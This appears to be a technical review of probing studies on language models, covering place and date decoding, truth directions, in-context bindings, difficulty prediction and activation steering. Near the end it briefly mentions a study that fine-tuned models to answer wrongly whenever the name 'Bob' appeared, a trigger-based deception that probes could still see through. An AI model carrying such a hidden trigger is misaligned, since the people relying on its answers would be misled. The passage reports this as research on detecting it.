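Some names contain clues to location. About a quarter of the world places originally had a state or province attached, and Gurnee and Tegmark kept it in forms such as "Iowa's Dallas County". Spelling also hints at the local language. To measure these clues, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the coordinates from counts of two- to four-letter sequences in each name, without a language model. R² was 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for American places and 0.33 for New York places.

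Garg then calculates how much of the gap between the spelling-only score and a perfect score each probe closes. On world places, the Llama-2-7B probe closes (0.881 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 69%, and the Pythia-2.8B probe only 33%. If Pythia-410M scored 0.6, spelling could explain all of it. On New York places, even Llama-2-70B's score of 0.359 lies within the 95% interval for spelling alone, 0.29 to 0.37. Garg suggests that the likely clues are borough names and numbers in the place names.

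Barenholtz used a different baseline, static word vectors such as GloVe. These give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that appear near it in a large corpus. A name's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The table compares static vectors with the two language models on only the names that GloVe covers. Pythia's score for places is slightly higher on these names than on the full set. The last column shows how well the predictions order places within the same country.

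| Source of the prediction | Latitude, R² | Longitude, R² | Year of death, R² | Latitude within countries, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B, last token's input vector | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B, average of the name's input vectors | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-2.8B, best layer on validation data | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
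| Llama-2-7B, best layer on validation data | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Mean of the true country or century | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0 |

A probe on the input vectors, before the first layer has run, explains half the variance in place coordinates, so code that saved the wrong layer could still produce a respectable-looking R² of 0.5.

### Smaller models and smaller samples

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) found in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* that language models encode limited geographic information and that larger models do best. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the limited information to the models' small size, since the largest had 345 million parameters.

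Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, ran the world-places test on GPT-2, Pythia, four similar model families, and several models like BERT. They could extract some geographical information even from the smallest models, and scores rose consistently with size. Other factors also mattered, since BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, matched Pythia-1B. Like Gurnee and Tegmark, they plot the scores but don't list the exact values.

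Larger models also have wider activations, and Godey and colleagues tried to rule this out as the cause. They doubled the width by joining each activation to a copy of itself, and scores fell slightly. But this control can't settle the question. If a ridge probe puts weights $w_1$ on the original entries and $w_2$ on the copies, its predictions depend only on $w_1 + w_2$. The penalty is smallest when the two are equal, and then

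$$\lambda\left(\lVert w_1\rVert^2 + \lVert w_2\rVert^2\right) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w_1 + w_2\rVert^2$$

Probing the doubled activation is equivalent to probing the original with a weaker penalty, so the probe gains no new directions. Barenholtz's control, which reduced every activation to 300 principal components, is more convincing. It lowered R² by at most 0.03 and preserved most of the gap between Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B. No similar published comparison covers Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B.

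In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) probed 17 models for the coordinates of 45 world cities, using the last token of prompts such as "The city of Paris". They found that decoding did not clearly improve with model size.

| Model | Latitude, R² | Longitude, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.62 | 0.66 |
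| Qwen3-14B | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The small number of cities probably explains the difference from the other studies. Each probe learned from 36 cities and had between 1,024 and 8,192 weights to fit, so the shortage of examples limits the score more than the model does. With 45 cities, an R² of 0.6 also has a standard error of roughly 0.09. If the cities are mostly well known, even a small model has probably seen their names often enough to locate them. The result is still useful to someone working on a laptop, because 45 cities are enough to get a score well above zero from Qwen3-0.6B, while shuffled labels gave scores near zero.

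### The rise through the layers

In Gurnee and Tegmark's models, R² rose smoothly over the first half of the layers, then levelled off. The plateau would therefore start near layer 12 in Pythia-410M and layer 8 in Pythia-1B. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) reports the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, using a probe that also learns which functions of a date or place are easiest to decode. A later section uses this profile to test extraction code.

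One reason for the rise is that 97% of the names consist of several tokens in Pythia's tokenizer, with a median of three. The last token's input vector may therefore represent only a fragment such as "ieri", and attention has to bring in information from the earlier tokens. This seems to matter more for people than for places. Averaging the input vectors of the whole name raises R² for year of death from 0.34 to 0.52, half of the way to the best layer's 0.70, but raises R² for latitude only from 0.50 to 0.52. The rest of the gain comes from what the layers compute from the tokens.

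The best layer differs between studies. Barenholtz used validation data to select layer 24 of 32 for places in both models, while Godey and colleagues usually got their best results from the last layer. When scores are nearly the same across layers, small differences can determine which layer scores best, so a best layer at 70% of the depth instead of 100% does not indicate a fault.

The text before a name can also affect the scores. In Llama-2-70B, a prompt asking for the latitude and longitude made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably. Writing names in capitals also lowered them. A pipeline that puts many names in one long prompt might therefore get poor scores from a model that handles each name well on its own.

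### A map or a list of countries?

A probe can get a high R² on world places even if the model has no internal map. Suppose a model has only a separate direction for each country, with an activation of 1 along it for places in that country and 0 otherwise. A probe could then predict latitude by giving each direction a weight equal to that country's average latitude. The geography would be in the probe's weights, learned from the labels, and not in the model. This could work well, since predicting each place's coordinates from the average for its true country gives an R² of 0.96 to 0.97 (last row of the earlier table).

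Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the probe relied on country directions by leaving out one country at a time from its training data. A probe that did would have no weight for the missing country. For each place, they measured proximity error, the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to that place's true position than its own prediction is. Random predictions score 0.5. In Llama-2-7B, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when the country was left out. The probes put missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position.

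They call this weak evidence for a map, because the model could also have directions for larger regions. A probe not trained on Portugal could place it near Spain by using a direction for southern Europe. Barenholtz left out whole continents, which removes most of that help, and probes on every representation did worse than guessing the continent's average position. For the two language models and the word vectors, R² was between −0.94 and −0.22.

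The activations also contain some information about location within countries. Barenholtz removed everything from the activations that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained new probes on what was left. Overall R² fell to 0.01 or less, but within countries the predicted latitudes still had a correlation of 0.47 with the true ones in Pythia-2.8B and 0.55 in Llama-2-7B. Only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, so a correlation of 0.47 there adds just 0.01 to R². Ordinary probes reach only 0.20 and 0.35 within countries, probably because differences between countries dominate their fit. Modell's results suggest that some of the information consists of labels for smaller regions, since many American states were approximately linearly separated in Llama-2-7B.

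The evidence best supports the reading that the models represent a place's country and region strongly, and the ordering of places within them more weakly. Static vectors reach a similar score without processing the name. Barenholtz used vectors with one entry per Wikipedia article, which distinguish places that share a name, and found an R² of 0.79 for each coordinate. The values for Pythia-2.8B on the same places were 0.77 and 0.81.

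For dates, the result depends on how much of the timeline is left out. Leaving out a single century raised Llama-2-7B's proximity error only from 0.129 to 0.133, since most centuries have neighbours on both sides. Leaving out a fifth of the historical figures at a time, in order of death date, lowered R² from 0.70 to 0.11 in Pythia-2.8B.

### Linear relation decoding

Most facts connect one name to another, such as France to Paris or Miles Davis to the trumpet. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies when a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) can approximate a model's computation of such a relation. Its method comes from earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues.

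In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation at the subject, Miles Davis, in a middle layer. Let F(s, c) be the final activation at the last token, from which the model predicts "trumpet", with c standing for the rest of the prompt. For each of eight example prompts, the method computes the Jacobian $J_i$, a matrix that records how much each entry of the final activation changes when each entry of s changes slightly. The map is then

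$$F(s,c) \approx \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left[F(s_i,c_i) - J_i s_i\right]$$

where β is a scaling factor chosen for each relation. At a width of 2,048, W has about 4.2 million entries. Ordinary regression could not fit so many numbers to eight pairs of activations, but each Jacobian provides a full matrix.

Merullo and colleagues judge the map by its faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is how often the map leads to the same next token as the full model. Causality is how often editing s with the map makes the model give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They rely mainly on causality, because a model that gives the same answer to every prompt can have high faithfulness.

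This test differs from a linear probe because W approximates what the model itself computes, whereas a probe learns from labels. A relation can fail this test even if a probe trained on hundreds of labelled names would decode it.

### Co-occurrence thresholds

Merullo and colleagues measured 24 relations in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each relation, they calculated the average number of times a subject and its object appeared together in the training data. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with this average, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject appeared on its own and 0.59 for the object.

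Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs had appeared together in the training data at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B, so the smallest model needed the most exposure. The two OLMo models give the fairest comparison because both trained on versions of the same dataset, Dolma. With just three models, though, Merullo and colleagues say only that model size may have an effect.

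Causality seemed to depend on how often a relation's pairs had appeared together so far, not on the stage of training. Relations that had passed the threshold by an early checkpoint, at 41 billion tokens, already tended to have high causality. Pairs that appear together 4,000 times in 2 trillion tokens would appear together about 600 times in Pythia's 300 billion if the text were similar, which is below the threshold for all three tested models. A relation that is linear in OLMo-1B may well not be linear in Pythia-1B, though nobody has measured the threshold for that model.

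A model can also give the right answers for a relation that an affine map captures poorly. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the correct constellation for 84% of stars, but the affine map's causality was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data.

### How the choice of names changes the score

The thresholds compare whole relations, but the same logic probably applies to individual pairs within one. Suppose the map for capitals works for 95% of the countries that appear with their capital at least 4,000 times and for 30% of the others. A researcher who tests 50 familiar countries, 45 of them above the threshold, gets

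$$\frac{45 \times 0.95 + 5 \times 0.30}{50} = 0.885$$

Another researcher tests 190 countries on the same model with the same code. If 60 are above the threshold, the score is

$$\frac{60 \times 0.95 + 130 \times 0.30}{190} = 0.505$$

Godey and colleagues found a milder version of this effect for coordinates in Pythia. Errors tended to be smaller for places in countries whose names were common in the training data, although the correlation was not significant in the smallest model. A place's population made no difference. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but their errors were more unequal across countries. Results on European towns may therefore overstate how well a model would do on towns in South Asia or Oceania, where Pythia-1B did poorly.

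Restricting the list of places can also lower R² even if the prediction errors stay the same size. Suppose a probe's latitudes are typically off by 10 degrees. For places around the world, whose latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, R² is 1 − 100/625, or 0.84. For places in one region, whose latitudes have a standard deviation of 8 degrees, the same errors give an R² of 1 − 100/64, or −0.56.

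A single answer can also dominate a relation. Merullo and colleagues dropped a relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica, so a map could have been right that often while ignoring the landmark.

Most published scores are for fairly well-known names. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only world places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, and roughly the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. They released these lists and the split into training and test names, so a researcher who uses both can rule out the choice of names as the cause of a difference in scores.

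## Truth, problem difficulty and bindings made in the prompt

A model cannot read truth, problem difficulty or a binding made in the prompt from a single word. To recognise that "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false, it has to recall which country Chicago is in and compare that with the country in the sentence. For a pairing that exists only in the prompt, such as which person has which task, it has to look up the right line of a list. The difficulty of a maths problem depends on the whole problem. Results for models near one billion parameters differ greatly across the three. Difficulty is fairly easy to decode at half a billion parameters, bindings appear somewhere between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, and the few published scores for truth are mostly poor or hard to interpret.

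### True and false statements in Llama-2

The best-known evidence for a truth direction comes from larger models. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote several sets of simple statements, each with its own template, about cities and their countries, Spanish words and their meanings, and the relative size of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). Other sets negate these statements with "not" or join two of them with "and" or "or". They trained probes on the activations at the final full stop in one or two sets and tested the probes on the others.

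This is also the study that proposed the mass-mean probe. For test statements from the same set as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark adjust its score to

$$\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. The adjustment stops a few widely varying entries from dominating the score. On a small dataset it needs care, because Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The Spanish set has 354 statements, and even GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions.

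Probes transferred better in larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. In the 7B model, the number comparisons clustered by surface features instead, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". Marks and Tegmark concluded that language models represent truth linearly "at sufficient scale". Their smallest model had 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the claim applies to a model with one billion.

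They also checked that the probes were not just detecting probable text. In the 70B model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability was 0.95 for Spanish translations but −0.89 for the negated versions. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements in datasets where likelier statements tend to be false.

### Negated and reversed statements

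A probe's accuracy on one set of statements is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Garg compares the published transfer scores with those of a classifier that sees only the words. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the word classifier gets every statement wrong, because it has learned that sentences beginning with "eighty" tend to be true, and in the new set they tend to be false. The mass-mean probe on Llama-2-13B does almost as badly, with an accuracy of 0.07, and the one on the 70B model reaches only 0.55.

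Negation causes the same problem. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that a direction trained on affirmative statements about cities works on affirmative scientific facts but fails on negated statements. Training on both affirmative and negated statements fixes this, and the resulting direction also works on statements joined with "and" or "or".

Whether a truth probe generalizes to negated statements also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on affirmative statements have an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in early layers but generalize to them in middle layers. Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression in Llama-2-13B, where the truth directions for the city statements and their negations start out opposite, become perpendicular and finally align. A correct pipeline should therefore produce an AUROC near 0 on negated statements at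 an early layer, even though such a low value usually indicates swapped labels.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer to negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, and tests this on Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. It counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a model can pass with a direction that does barely better than chance. If the proposal is right, changing the type of probe won't fix poor transfer in a small model.

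### How a truth direction can form

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model that only predicts text learns to separate true from false because false statements tend to appear near each other, so detecting one helps it predict the next. Their evidence from real text is weak. In annotated news articles, pairs of events both labelled "certainly false" were about twice as common as expected by chance. But these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so the strike in "The strike did not take place" would be labelled false even if the sentence is accurate.

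Their main argument is a model with a single attention layer. It trains on sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing whether the first pair is true saves the model

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

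bits when it predicts the second attribute. This is one bit at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, so the incentive is weak when falsehoods are rare.

The trained layer compares the stated attribute with the one it has memorised. For a subject x and attribute y, it adds roughly

$$\zeta = -\alpha e_x + \alpha e_{g^{-1}(y)} + \beta u_{g(x)} - \beta u_y$$

to the stream. Here g(x) is the correct attribute of x, $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that y belongs to, and the e and u vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. For "France, Paris" everything cancels and ζ is zero. For "France, Tokyo" nothing cancels, and the squared length of ζ is 2α² + 2β².

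No linear probe can separate the two cases at this point, as Ravfogel and colleagues prove for their model. The next step, normalisation, makes them separable by dividing the activation by its length. With α = β = 1, attention at the attribute averages over two tokens and so halves ζ, which then has a squared length of 1 in the false case. The activation already contains two other unit vectors, one for the token and one for its position, so its squared length is 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one. After normalisation, the position entry is $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, for every true pair and $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.58, for every false one, and a probe that uses only this entry separates them perfectly.

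Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters of a one-layer model. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly decodable only after about 7,500, and did so abruptly. They found a similar sequence in small transformers, with a width of 256 and two to nine layers, trained on ordinary sentences about one relation at a time. By the end of training, the final layer separated true from false almost perfectly. A narrow activation can therefore contain a truth direction, at least for a single relation that the model has learned thoroughly.

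Their tests on pretrained models cover only Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. In every middle and late layer of Llama-3-8B, a linear classifier was over 95% accurate on statements about the languages people speak. For Pythia-6.9B, they ran tests across training checkpoints using groups of four statements, and the probe predicted whether the surrounding statements were true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Truth probe, AUROC |
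|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The two phases overlap here, perhaps because a real model is continually exposed to new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation produces the separation in Pythia-6.9B. The separation builds up gradually over many layers, so the one-layer mechanism is at most one of several. The last row is the most useful for work with Pythia-1B, because a model almost seven times as large reaches only 0.83, even with several statements as evidence.

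### Truth probes near one billion parameters

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports the lowest score, a truth-probe AUROC of 0.59 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. The 3B model in the same family scores 0.94, and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters score 0.96 and 0.98. Under the normal approximation, an AUROC of 0.59 means the class means are about a third of a standard deviation apart, compared with 2.2 standard deviations for 0.94. Scores for sentiment and harmful requests change far less between neighbouring model sizes. However, the jump for truth was observed in only one pair of models, and the exact size at which truth becomes decodable could depend on the statements used.

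*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) probed GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on three datasets of questions and claims. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers to prompts, largely because their probabilities were better calibrated. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on correct answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but was 1.7 points worse on BoolQ. The probe's advantage over plain prompting may therefore come mostly from having seen labelled examples. A good score on BoolQ would not show that a probe transfers to new topics or negated statements.

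*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits a law to probe errors in the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models and uses it to predict errors in the 7B to 72B models, on tasks that include truth. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in about 30 of 44 cases, compared with only about 15 when the error was assumed to stay at the 3B model's level. Probe errors in this family seem to change with size in a fairly regular way, so a weak score at 0.5B may still help predict scores in larger Qwen models.

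Truth is still not a good positive control at one billion parameters, because overlap between true and false statements in Llama-3.2-1B would match the published result.

### Bindings across Pythia

A binding connects two items, such as a person and a task. If the prompt supplies the pairs, the model doesn't need facts about the world, so missing knowledge can't explain a small model's failure. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, measured when during training Pythia models learn to track such pairs. Each prompt lists six names with a one-word task for each, continues with distracting tokens, and ends with a query such as "The task for Anna is:". The names and tasks are redrawn for every prompt. A logistic regression predicts Anna's task from the residual stream at the last token, choosing among 25 possible tasks.

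A probe with no information would be right 4% of the time by chance. A probe that identified the six tasks in the prompt, but not which was Anna's, would be right one time in six (16.7%), so only a score above that is evidence of a binding.

| Model | Accuracy at the end of training, middle layer |
|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | about 0.167 or lower |
| Pythia-410M | about 0.167 or lower |
| Pythia-1B, 1.4B and 6.9B | 0.65 to 0.71 |

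Ravulapalli and Chadha left out Pythia-2.8B because some of its checkpoints have duplicate weights, which a later section discusses. In another set of measurements, the probe's accuracy on Pythia-410M stayed between 0.058 and 0.150 throughout training. All of these values are above 0.04, so the probe may have detected some information about which tasks the prompt mentioned.

Most of the improvement happens between 410M and 1B, and models above 1B score about the same. Extra width is unlikely to explain such a large rise, because it tends to lower held-out accuracy. Depth alone cannot explain the rise either, because the 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M model. OLMo-2-1B showed a similar trend, with accuracy ending at 2.33 times the baseline, but this is weaker evidence because the code that produced those probes is missing.

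An accuracy of 0.7 is well above chance, but the probe still misclassifies 30% of examples. Accuracy also depends heavily on the procedure. A separate implementation, which chose its layer using other data, reached 0.972 on Pythia-1.4B, though its results for Pythia-410M still showed no significant improvement during training. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was only about 0.38, roughly 0.32 below the best layer, so a pipeline that saves only the last layer would miss much of what a linear probe can recover.

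Probes can also do poorly on new wording. In one test on Pythia-1.4B, a probe was trained on 20 examples per task and tested on prompts that used a different template. It was right on only 14% of the prompts that the model itself answered wrongly. The new template, the small training set and the use of the final state, which is a poor choice for probing, could each have lowered the score, and the test doesn't separate them. A single template and a middle layer are a better starting point for reproducing the higher scores.

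Probes also recover pairs stated in the prompt more accurately than pairs that have since been updated. On a task about the contents of boxes, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes recovered the initial contents with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the contents after changes with an accuracy of only 0.00 to 0.29.

### Problem difficulty

Half-billion-parameter models do much better on difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) probed 60 models, mostly from the Qwen and Llama families, with 500 problems from each of several datasets. Difficulty ratings for AMC (American maths competitions) and Codeforces (programming problems) are based on human results, while those for GSM8K (school-level word problems) are based on how often language models solved each problem. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty on held-out problems.

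| Model | AMC | Codeforces | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 0.839 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 0.837 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.832 | 0.571 | 0.407 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.826 | 0.677 | 0.504 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.843 | 0.572 | 0.465 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.851 | 0.612 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.880 | 0.698 | 0.527 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.580 |

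The formula used earlier for dates and places converts a correlation of 0.84 on AMC to an AUROC of about 0.91, and 0.88 to about 0.93. Difficulty therefore misses the threshold for "cleanly linear" even in the largest models, though the smallest models come close to the largest.

Lugoloobi and Russell describe the trend with a power law for the gap to a perfect correlation,

$$1 - \rho = C N^{-a}$$

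where ρ is now the rank correlation and N the number of parameters. For AMC, a is 0.045, so doubling a model's size shrinks the gap by only 3%. The law explains 40% of the variation between models on a logarithmic scale. There are clear exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which scores 0.833 and so falls just below the 0.5B version. The trend is steeper for Codeforces (0.066) and shallower for GSM8K (0.020).

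Lugoloobi and Russell attribute the low GSM8K scores to the source of the labels, and argue that models encode how hard a problem is for humans better than how hard it is for other models. But GSM8K's school word problems probably also span a narrower range of difficulty than competition problems do, and a narrower range lowers a correlation, just as a narrow range of latitudes lowers R².

Surface clues may account for much of the AMC score. Harder competition problems tend to use more technical vocabulary, and the study gives no baseline from word counts or problem length. The scores are also the best across all layers and several token positions, which inflates them somewhat. Difficulty is still a usable control for checking code, as are French and inflection.

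*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains probes to predict, before a model starts its answer, whether that model will solve the problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probes' AUROC is 0.84 on MATH, 0.72 on GSM8K and 0.71 on AIME. For the 7B version, it is about the same on MATH but higher on GSM8K (0.78) and AIME (0.77). The labels depend on the model, so the probing task differs between the two sizes even on the same problems.

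### When a probe fails on a small model

If a linear probe fails on truth or bindings and the code is correct, the model may not compute the property at all, or it may compute it in a form that no weighted sum can read. A nonlinear probe could help distinguish these cases. For example, in the one-layer truth model before normalisation, true and false pairs differ only in the length of the activation. A linear probe fails there, but a small neural network could learn to compute the length.

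Even when a nonlinear probe succeeds, the probe rather than the model may have computed whether a statement is true. Suppose an activation contains both the country that the model recalled for Chicago and the country named in the sentence, but the model never compares them. The probe could learn the comparison from the labels and correctly classify statements about new cities.

A neural-network probe's failure is harder to interpret because the probe can overfit, as one probably did on the news headlines. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), neural-network probes also did worse than logistic regression at separating true from false statements. Such a failure is evidence against the model encoding the concept only if the probe had enough training examples and the researcher also tried other layers and tokens.

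The model's own answers are also evidence of what it has learned. If Pythia-410M reliably gives "the United States" a higher probability than "Canada" after "The city of Chicago is in", it has learned where Chicago is. Correct answers do not guarantee a truth direction, though, since the one-layer model learned its facts long before truth became linearly decodable.

A probe can often find the correct information in a model's activations even when the model answers wrongly. On one set of 400 binding prompts, the final Pythia-1.4B checkpoint was wrong 272 times, and a probe at a selected layer found the right task in 225 of those cases. *Legible Failures* (2026), an earlier study of the same task, found that probe accuracy on wrong answers exceeded the baseline by 0.196 on average across its models. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) deliberately fine-tuned models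 to give wrong answers when the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts with the name Alice, where the answers were correct, still found the correct label in Bob's prompts.

The top answer also omits information contained in the other scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which two candidates score 0 and −2 when the first is correct, and 0 and −1 when the second is correct. The model always picks the first, but the second score shows which one is correct. They therefore trained one probe on Pythia-1.4B's final activation and another on its scores for the 25 tasks. At the last checkpoint, they detected no advantage for the activation on prompts the model had answered wrongly. This comparison is needed before concluding that an activation contains information missing from the output.

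The most informative test for truth uses facts that the small model can complete. The researcher keeps only the cities for which the model gives the correct country a higher probability than the alternatives, writes a true and a false statement about each, and puts both statements in either the training set or the test set. If a linear probe fails on these statements and a nonlinear one succeeds, the activation contains the facts in a form that a linear probe can't decode. If both fail with plenty of data and at several layers, the most likely explanation is that the model can recall the country when completing a sentence but doesn't check whether a country already named in the text is correct.

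## Whether a decodable direction also changes the output

A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use, so researchers often steer the model with the concept's direction. They add the direction to the activations during a forward pass and check whether the output changes. Steering also tests the code that writes to the residual stream, which probing never runs. But steering can fail in a small model even when the code is correct and the probe's AUROC is close to 1. Two studies from 2026 measured steering in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, and they seem to disagree about whether it works in those models at all.

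### Reading intermediate layers through the output matrix

A model normally applies its output matrix only after the last layer, following a normalisation step. Billa applies both to the residual stream after every layer ℓ, a technique called the logit lens, and counts how often the top-scoring token is the correct next word:

$$A_{\mathrm{lin}}(\ell) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_v C(h_\ell^{(i)})_v = t_i\right], \qquad C(h) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)$$

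Here $W_U$ is the output matrix and $t_i$ is the correct token for prompt $i$. For "Paris is the capital of", a layer is counted as correct only if "France" scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary. The measure needs no training, so it can't overfit, and chance accuracy is practically zero.

Billa steers with the mean difference d between prompts with one answer, such as "Europe", and prompts with the other. Billa adds d to the second group and records ΔP, the change in the probability of "Europe". If C is roughly linear, then

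$$C(h+d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

so the effect depends on which tokens C(d) favours. Suppose "Europe" has a probability of 0.10. If C(d) adds 2 to its score and nothing to the others, the probability rises to 0.45. If C(d) adds 2 to every token's score, nothing changes. A high $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ suggests that "Europe" prompts already score "Europe" highest and "Asia" prompts "Asia", in which case the difference between their means should favour "Europe". The approximation leaves out the layers that come after the edit, so it should work best near the end of the network.

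Billa tested whether decodable directions also change the output, using 25 families of prompts, each with two possible one-token answers. In Gemma-2-2B, the continent family had a peak $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ of 0.41, and steering raised the target's probability by up to 0.198. Both values were zero for the family that contrasts natural and artificial things. Across families, the rank correlation between peak $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ and the largest increase in the target's probability was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

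$A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ can also be high when the model doesn't distinguish the two answers. If both answers are equally common, a layer that always ranks "he" first scores 0.5, and no family exceeds 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B. Even or odd numbers are a likely example. Their peak $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ was 0.27, but steering added only 0.006, and the target token ranked below 13,000th in C(d).

The best layer for steering is often later than the best layer for probing. In Billa's five broader sets of prompts, such as arithmetic and geography, $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ on Gemma-2-2B was zero in layers 0 to 15 of 26 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Billa found the same pattern when steering OLMo-2-1B-Instruct from "London" towards "Paris". Steering at layer 8 of 16, where $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ was zero, did not change the completions, but at layer 13, where it was 0.60, the model completed "The capital of England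 is" with "Paris". A researcher who steers only at the middle layer, where many probes do well, could mistake the unchanged output for a bug.

### Steering effects from Pythia-160M to 6.9B

Billa repeated the test on five Pythia models, using the 23 families whose answers are single tokens in Pythia's vocabulary.

| Model | Mean peak $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ | Families with peak above 0.1 | Mean ΔP | Correlation of peak $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ with ΔP |
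|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.055 | 5 of 23 | 0.011 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.075 | 6 of 23 | 0.038 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.087 | 7 of 23 | 0.022 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.111 | 9 of 23 | 0.030 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.118 | 9 of 23 | 0.037 | 0.86 |

Billa calls the families in the third column steerable, but bases that label on $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$, not on a measured steering effect. The measured effect is largest at 410M and lower at 1B, so it doesn't grow steadily with size. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) even found that refusal became harder to steer as the models got larger. The correlations are also imprecise because they cover only 23 families, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.68 isn't meaningful, though the rise from 0.42 to 0.86 is probably real.

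An average ΔP of 0.02 to 0.04 is small, and a few families probably account for most of it. On Gemma-2-2B, five of the 24 families with a measured effect produced 71% of the total. Sentiment was not among those five, and steering it raised the probability of the target word by only 0.019, although sentiment is among the easiest concepts to decode from much smaller models. Steering Pythia-1B with a concept chosen for its probe score is therefore likely to have a small effect, if any.

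### Accurate probes at layers where steering does nothing

Billa also trained logistic regression probes on Gemma-2-2B for the five broader sets of prompts. The probes' cross-validated accuracy was above 93% at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. For arithmetic, the two increases were closer, at 0.113 and 0.130.

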